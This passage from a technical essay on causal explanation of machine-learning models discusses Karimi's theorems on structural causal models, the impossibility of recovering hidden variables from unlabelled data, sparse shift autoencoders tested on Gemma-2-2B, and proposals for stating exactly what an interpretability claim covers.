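| A decision | Why did the model make it? Why would it have differed if the input had been different? | Counterfactual |

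He counts an answer as accurate and complete if it exactly matches what the true SCM implies. In his sufficiency theorem, he proves that anyone with the true SCM can answer all six questions. Its equations and noise terms determine the distribution of the data. Following the equations from input to output shows how the model works, and abduction, action and prediction explain single decisions. In his necessity theorem, he proves that an SCM with a wrong equation or a wrong noise distribution answers at least one of the questions wrongly.

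Necessity follows almost directly from Karimi's assumption that any two different SCMs under consideration differ in their answer to at least one of the six questions. A wrong SCM must then get at least one answer wrong. But the assumption can fail. In the hospital example, a patient dies if the random number U₃ is below her risk of death. Suppose she dies if 1 − U₃ is below it instead. This is a different equation, but 1 − U₃ is also equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the death rates, the results of every trial and the probabilities for each individual patient all stay the same. Nobody who wants an explanation would care which equation is right.

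Karimi could reply that the question about underlying factors is a request for the equations and noise terms themselves, as he treats it in his proof. The two SCMs would then have different answers to that question. But the theorem would be true by definition, because answering one of the six questions would mean giving the SCM.

The theorem also applies only when someone wants all six answers, and a person with one question usually needs much less. For example, an auditor who asks whether a bank's model uses postcodes doesn't need to know what causes people to default.

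To prove sufficiency, Karimi assumes that the SCM has no loops and no unmeasured confounders. The simulated subscription business breaks the second assumption, because the data leave out how much each customer needs the product. The theorem seems to depend little on this assumption, since anyone who had the full SCM would also know how need affects discounts and renewals. The assumption becomes important when someone has to infer the SCM from data.

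### One SCM for two systems

The theorems refer to a single true SCM of the process that generated the data, but the six questions concern both that process and the model. Two banks could train different models on the same records, so the SCM of the process doesn't show how either bank's model works. A model's code and weights provide its own SCM, but that SCM doesn't show what causes defaults.

Karimi assigns questions about bias in the environment to the world's SCM and questions about a model's internal architecture to the model's own SCM. For the theorems to cover all six questions, a single SCM has to contain both systems, with variables in the world feeding into the model's inputs.

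Questions about a decision can concern the model alone or both systems. In the loan example, the bank's code is enough to calculate what income the applicant would have had to enter on the form, but calculating how much she would actually have had to earn also requires the equation for her savings.

An answer can be complete by Karimi's definition even if nobody can understand it. A bank could completely answer both questions about the model by publishing the code and weights. Karimi accepts that people need a smaller explanation, and writes that even a perfect SCM of an image's pixels would be unhelpful until someone translated it into concepts the reader uses.

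### An ideal to approximate

Karimi presents the true SCM as an ideal that researchers will rarely reach. He compares it to the Bayes optimal classifier, which makes the fewest possible errors on a task. Researchers hardly ever know that classifier, but it is what they try to approximate. Karimi also concedes that he has replaced the hard problem of explanation with the equally hard problem of causal discovery. He thinks it is better to work on that problem openly than to keep inventing explanation methods with no rigorous way to judge them.

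The comparison with classifiers is weaker than it looks. Researchers can count two classifiers' errors on new data and pick the better one without knowing the best possible classifier. But if two SCMs imply the same observations, as SCMs with graphs in the same Markov equivalence class can, new observations won't show which is closer to the truth, though an experiment might. The true SCM is therefore a practical standard where people can intervene freely, as they can on a network but seldom on the world.

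Karimi also replies that partial causal knowledge is still valuable, because an explanation based on causal mechanisms should hold up better than one based on correlations when conditions change.

Sometimes a single fact about the graph is enough to make advice reliable, such as that the loan applicant's savings don't affect her income. But a causal model that is only roughly right can be worse than no causal model. In the loan example, the causal advice failed in more cases than the advice that ignored causes.

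Karimi allows that correlations may be enough for someone who only wants to detect patterns, biases or anomalies. That seems right, and it makes the necessity theorem less important in practice, because how much causal knowledge an explanation needs depends on how the person plans to use it.

### Finding the variables

According to Karimi, the remaining work is to find the variables and then the relations between them. Algorithms such as PC only find the relations. They start from a table like the hospital's, in which someone has already made columns for severity, treatment and death. A brain scan consists of pixels, and no single pixel represents a tumour, so the variables have to be found first.

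Most explanation methods don't find variables either. SHAP scores whatever features the model has, and saliency maps highlight pixels. TCAV tests whether a classifier responds to a concept such as stripes, but a person has to supply the concept. Karimi notes that TCAV therefore can't discover a concept nobody has thought of.

Karimi also writes that no single division into variables is correct for everyone. This is hard to reconcile with his sufficiency theorem, which refers to the "unique true" SCM. One SCM of the hospital might have a single variable for severity, another might have 20 variables for separate symptoms, and both could be correct. An explanation can therefore be complete only relative to a choice of variables.

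Causal representation learning is the attempt to learn both the variables and their relations from raw data. It usually assumes that hidden variables c produce the data x through an unknown function g:

x = g(c)

The task is to recover c from x. Researchers normally accept variables recovered in a different order or in different units, since neither changes what a variable stands for.

### Why raw data are not enough

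Suppose that two hidden variables, A and B, are independent and normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A device records two mixtures of them:

- x₁ ← 0.8 × A − 0.6 × B
- x₂ ← 0.6 × A + 0.8 × B

The two recordings are also independent and normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone who sees only the recordings could mistake x₁ and x₂ for the hidden variables, and no amount of such data would reveal the error. Intervening on A would reveal it, because raising A by 1 changes both recordings, x₁ by 0.8 and x₂ by 0.6.

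*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), by Francesco Locatello and others, proves that the problem is general. For any set of independent hidden variables, another set would produce exactly the same data. *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021) adds that changing any one variable in the original set changes every variable in the other. A method that recovers one set therefore fails to recover the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not show which set is right.

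In the device example, the problem arises because A and B are normally distributed. If they were not, an analyst could undo the linear mixing, for much the same reason that LiNGAM can find the direction of an arrow. But the theorem allows g to be any function, and then non-normality is not enough. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues cite the theorem and a 1999 result by Hyvärinen and Pajunen as proof that nobody can recover hidden variables from unlabelled data without assuming additional structure.

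Recovery may still succeed in practice, because a learning method can have a built-in bias toward some solutions, and the true variables may be among them. Locatello and others conclude that the method needs structure that leads it to a particular kind of solution, and the data need structure that makes this solution the true one. Researchers can't confirm from the data alone that the data have the right structure. The theorem also covers only hidden variables that don't affect one another. When they do, researchers also have to find the arrows between them.

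### What pairs of observations add

Interventions help because they change some of the hidden variables and leave the others alone. If someone uses the device before and after a change to A, the two recordings differ by a multiple of (0.8, 0.6), however large the change was. After a change to B, they differ by a multiple of (−0.6, 0.8). These two directions are enough to recover A and B, apart from their order and units. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues list other sources of the same kind of information, such as data from different environments or times, and assumptions that restrict how the variables mix.

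Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, apply this idea to language models. Their method uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts but not in all of them. For example, two descriptions of a picture frame might differ in colour and texture but not in shape. It works as follows:

1. Run the language model on both texts and subtract its final-layer activity at the end of one from its activity at the end of the other. Call the difference δ.
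2. Use an encoder, r, to turn δ into a list of concept changes.
3. Use a linear decoder, q, to turn the list back into a difference in activity.
4. Train both on many pairs to make the average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² as small as possible, while keeping the average number of concept changes per pair below a limit.

In practice, the limit applies to the total size of the changes, which is easier to optimise than their number. After training, each concept has its own direction in the network's activity, and researchers can steer the network by adding that direction.

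The limit in step 4 is essential because an autoencoder judged only on reconstruction could blend the concepts in any reversible way. The decoder could undo the blending without increasing the reconstruction error.

### When sentiment and topic change together

Suppose a network stores the sentiment s and the topic t of a restaurant review in two units, mixed in the same way as A and B:

- h₁ ← 0.8 × s − 0.6 × t
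- h₂ ← 0.6 × s + 0.8 × t

What the method can recover depends on how the paired reviews differ.

| Differences between paired reviews | What the method recovers |
|---|---|
| Some pairs differ only in sentiment, others only in topic | Both concepts |
| Some pairs differ only in sentiment, the rest in both | The direction for sentiment, but not the one for topic |
| Every pair differs in both, in varying proportions | Neither concept |
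| Every pair differs in both, in the same proportion | A single blend of the two |

When two reviews differ only in sentiment, the difference can be described with one concept change using the true directions, but would take two if the method treated h₁ and h₂ as the concepts. Limiting the number of changes therefore favours the true directions. When both concepts change in proportions that vary from pair to pair, the true directions and almost any others require two changes for every pair, so the limit doesn't help identify the true ones.

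If sentiment and topic always rise and fall by the same amount, every difference is a multiple of (0.2, 1.4). The shortest description then has a single concept, and using it to make a review more positive would also change the review's topic. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't separate sentiment from topic.

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues prove that the method recovers the concepts, up to order and scale, if, for each concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged between them change all the others. With two concepts, this requires some pairs that change only one. With three, pairs that change two at a time are enough, so nobody has to find pairs of texts that differ in only one concept. Two concepts may be correlated, as long as they don't always change together. The paper also cites a weaker condition that is also sufficient.

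The proof also assumes that the network stores the concepts linearly and in a way that keeps any combination of concept changes from cancelling out. It further assumes that the sizes of the changes vary continuously, which is hard to reconcile with a change such as switching from English to French.

### How well the method works

The researchers tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model. They scored it by the average correlation between the recovered concepts and the true labels, where 1 is perfect. The "ordinary" sparse autoencoders in the table learn from single texts instead of differences between texts.

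| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | Best ordinary sparse autoencoder | Probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial pairs: two correlated concepts, one change per pair | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (truthful answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Bias in Bios (biographies) | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The method's advantage is large on the artificial pairs, which fit the theorem well because only one concept changes at a time. The advantage is much smaller on the real datasets, and for refusal and biographies it is within the variation between runs. Probes trained on labels did better than the method on all four real datasets, as expected, because labels supply the information that the impossibility theorem shows is missing. The method is therefore mainly useful when no labels are available.

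To better test whether the method had separated a concept, the researchers used words for occupations to learn a direction that changes English into French, then applied it to words for household objects. The direction transferred well, whereas those from ordinary sparse autoencoders did no better than simple baselines.

The theorem assumes that the autoencoder has exactly as many dimensions as there are changing concepts. With more dimensions, the recovered concepts matched the labels much less well, but steering became more accurate. This result is harder to reconcile with the theory, and it means people may be able to control a network without separating its concepts cleanly.

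Even a perfect score would supply only part of a causal explanation, because the method finds variables but not the arrows between them.

### Stating exactly what a claim covers

In their position paper of February 2026, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues ask for something more modest than the true SCM. They want every causal claim about a network to specify the quantity that the researcher is trying to measure, the interventions that would measure it, and the alternatives that the evidence can't rule out. Here is how this might look for claims about sentiment in a network that predicts a review's star rating:

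| Claim | Quantity | Intervention | Alternatives left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment is decodable | How often a probe reads it correctly from the network's activity | None | The network may not use this information |
| Changing it changes ratings | The average change in rating over many reviews | Replace the activity that stands for sentiment | The replacement may change topic too, and other parts may have the same effect |
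| It was responsible for this rating | The change in the rating of this one review | The same replacement, in this review only | The answer may depend on what else the researcher holds fixed |

A probe that identifies sentiment correctly 92% of the time would support only the claim in the top row. That accuracy would not be enough evidence to say that the network "represents" sentiment.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that experiments like activation patching don't establish claims about a single instance, because such claims also require a model of what stays fixed. That seems too strong if the claim is about specific units, because a researcher can rerun the model on the same input and change only those units.

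The objection is sound when the claim is about a concept. Suppose the network predicts 3 + s + 0.5 × t stars, where s is sentiment and t is topic. For a review where both are 1, it predicts 4.5. If the sentiment had been −1, it would have predicted 2.5. A researcher who used the blended direction would change the topic to −1 as well and get 1.5. Both are correct results of an experiment on the network, but only 2.5 is the result of changing sentiment alone, and she can't know this unless she has separated the two concepts.

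How precisely researchers must separate concepts depends on the task. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues suggest that a classifier can work with any reversible linear mixture of the concepts. Steering may need only the group of directions that a concept occupies, while editing a single fact needs each element separately. They present this as a question for research rather than an established result, but it is a useful alternative to Karimi's all-or-nothing standard.

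Joshi, Mueller and colleagues also compared the wording of claims with the evidence for them in 50 papers on the internals of models. In about 53% of the claims, the wording could suggest a higher level of Pearl's ladder than the method reached. This figure is rough because language models classified the claims and agreed only moderately (0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and because the classification rules ignored hedges such as "may". The share falls to 47% without the claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase such as "the circuit". The researchers stress that the study measures how readers could misunderstand a paper, not whether its findings are wrong.

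Their proposal overlaps with Lin and Liu's and mainly adds the list of alternatives. For the network that computes XOR, that list would have had thousands of entries, so a reader would have known not to rely on any one of them.

### Judging explanations by their use

Many researchers may doubt that they need any of this if a method works. In December 2025, Neel Nanda and others argued for "pragmatic interpretability". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues describe this approach as choosing a measurable task that stands in for the researchers' real goal, and judging a method by its results on that task instead of by measures of a model's internals.

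The results for sparse shift autoencoders give this view some support. A company that wants to detect sycophancy and has labelled examples would do better with the probe, which scored 1.00, than with the method backed by a theorem, which scored 0.71. Steering also improved in the tests where the concepts were less cleanly separated.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on the substitute task matters only if it carries over to the real goal. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that stopped working when someone paraphrased the question. In their view, working out what the evidence identifies would let researchers predict such failures. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested this by making the predictions in advance. A pragmatist could respond by adding paraphrases to the test, which requires no theory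 of causation.

However, some failures can't show up in any test available beforehand. The model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk would have passed every test on past patients and would have failed only after a hospital acted on its predictions. Judging a method by its results works well if the test covers the conditions in which people will use it. When using the model changes those conditions, someone has to reason about what the change will cause.

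### Do SCMs suit human explanations?

Karimi also considers an objection to SCMs. People often explain events with intuitive theories about objects, forces and intentions, which don't translate easily into a fixed list of variables. For example, after two billiard balls collide, someone might ask what would have happened if a third ball hadn't been on the table. To answer, an SCM needs a variable for whether that ball is present, and equations for all the collisions that could happen with and without it. It would need the same for any other object someone might ask about. Karimi also gives the example of asking what would have happened if "a reasonable person" had acted differently, where it is unclear what the variable would be.

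He replies that researchers could extend SCMs with layers of more abstract variables that match how people organise their knowledge, but accepts that this work is unfinished and that other tools may prove better. He also says SCMs are only one principled framework for answering questions he regards as inherently causal.

The weaker claim survives the objection, because asking about a missing ball is still asking what would change if something were different. The necessity theorem is harder to defend as a guide to what explainers need. With a physics simulator that allows any object to be removed, a user could answer the question about the third ball, and every similar question, without anyone writing down an SCM. One could derive an SCM from the simulator for each arrangement of balls, but someone trying to understand the collision would learn more from the few laws of motion all those SCMs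 share.
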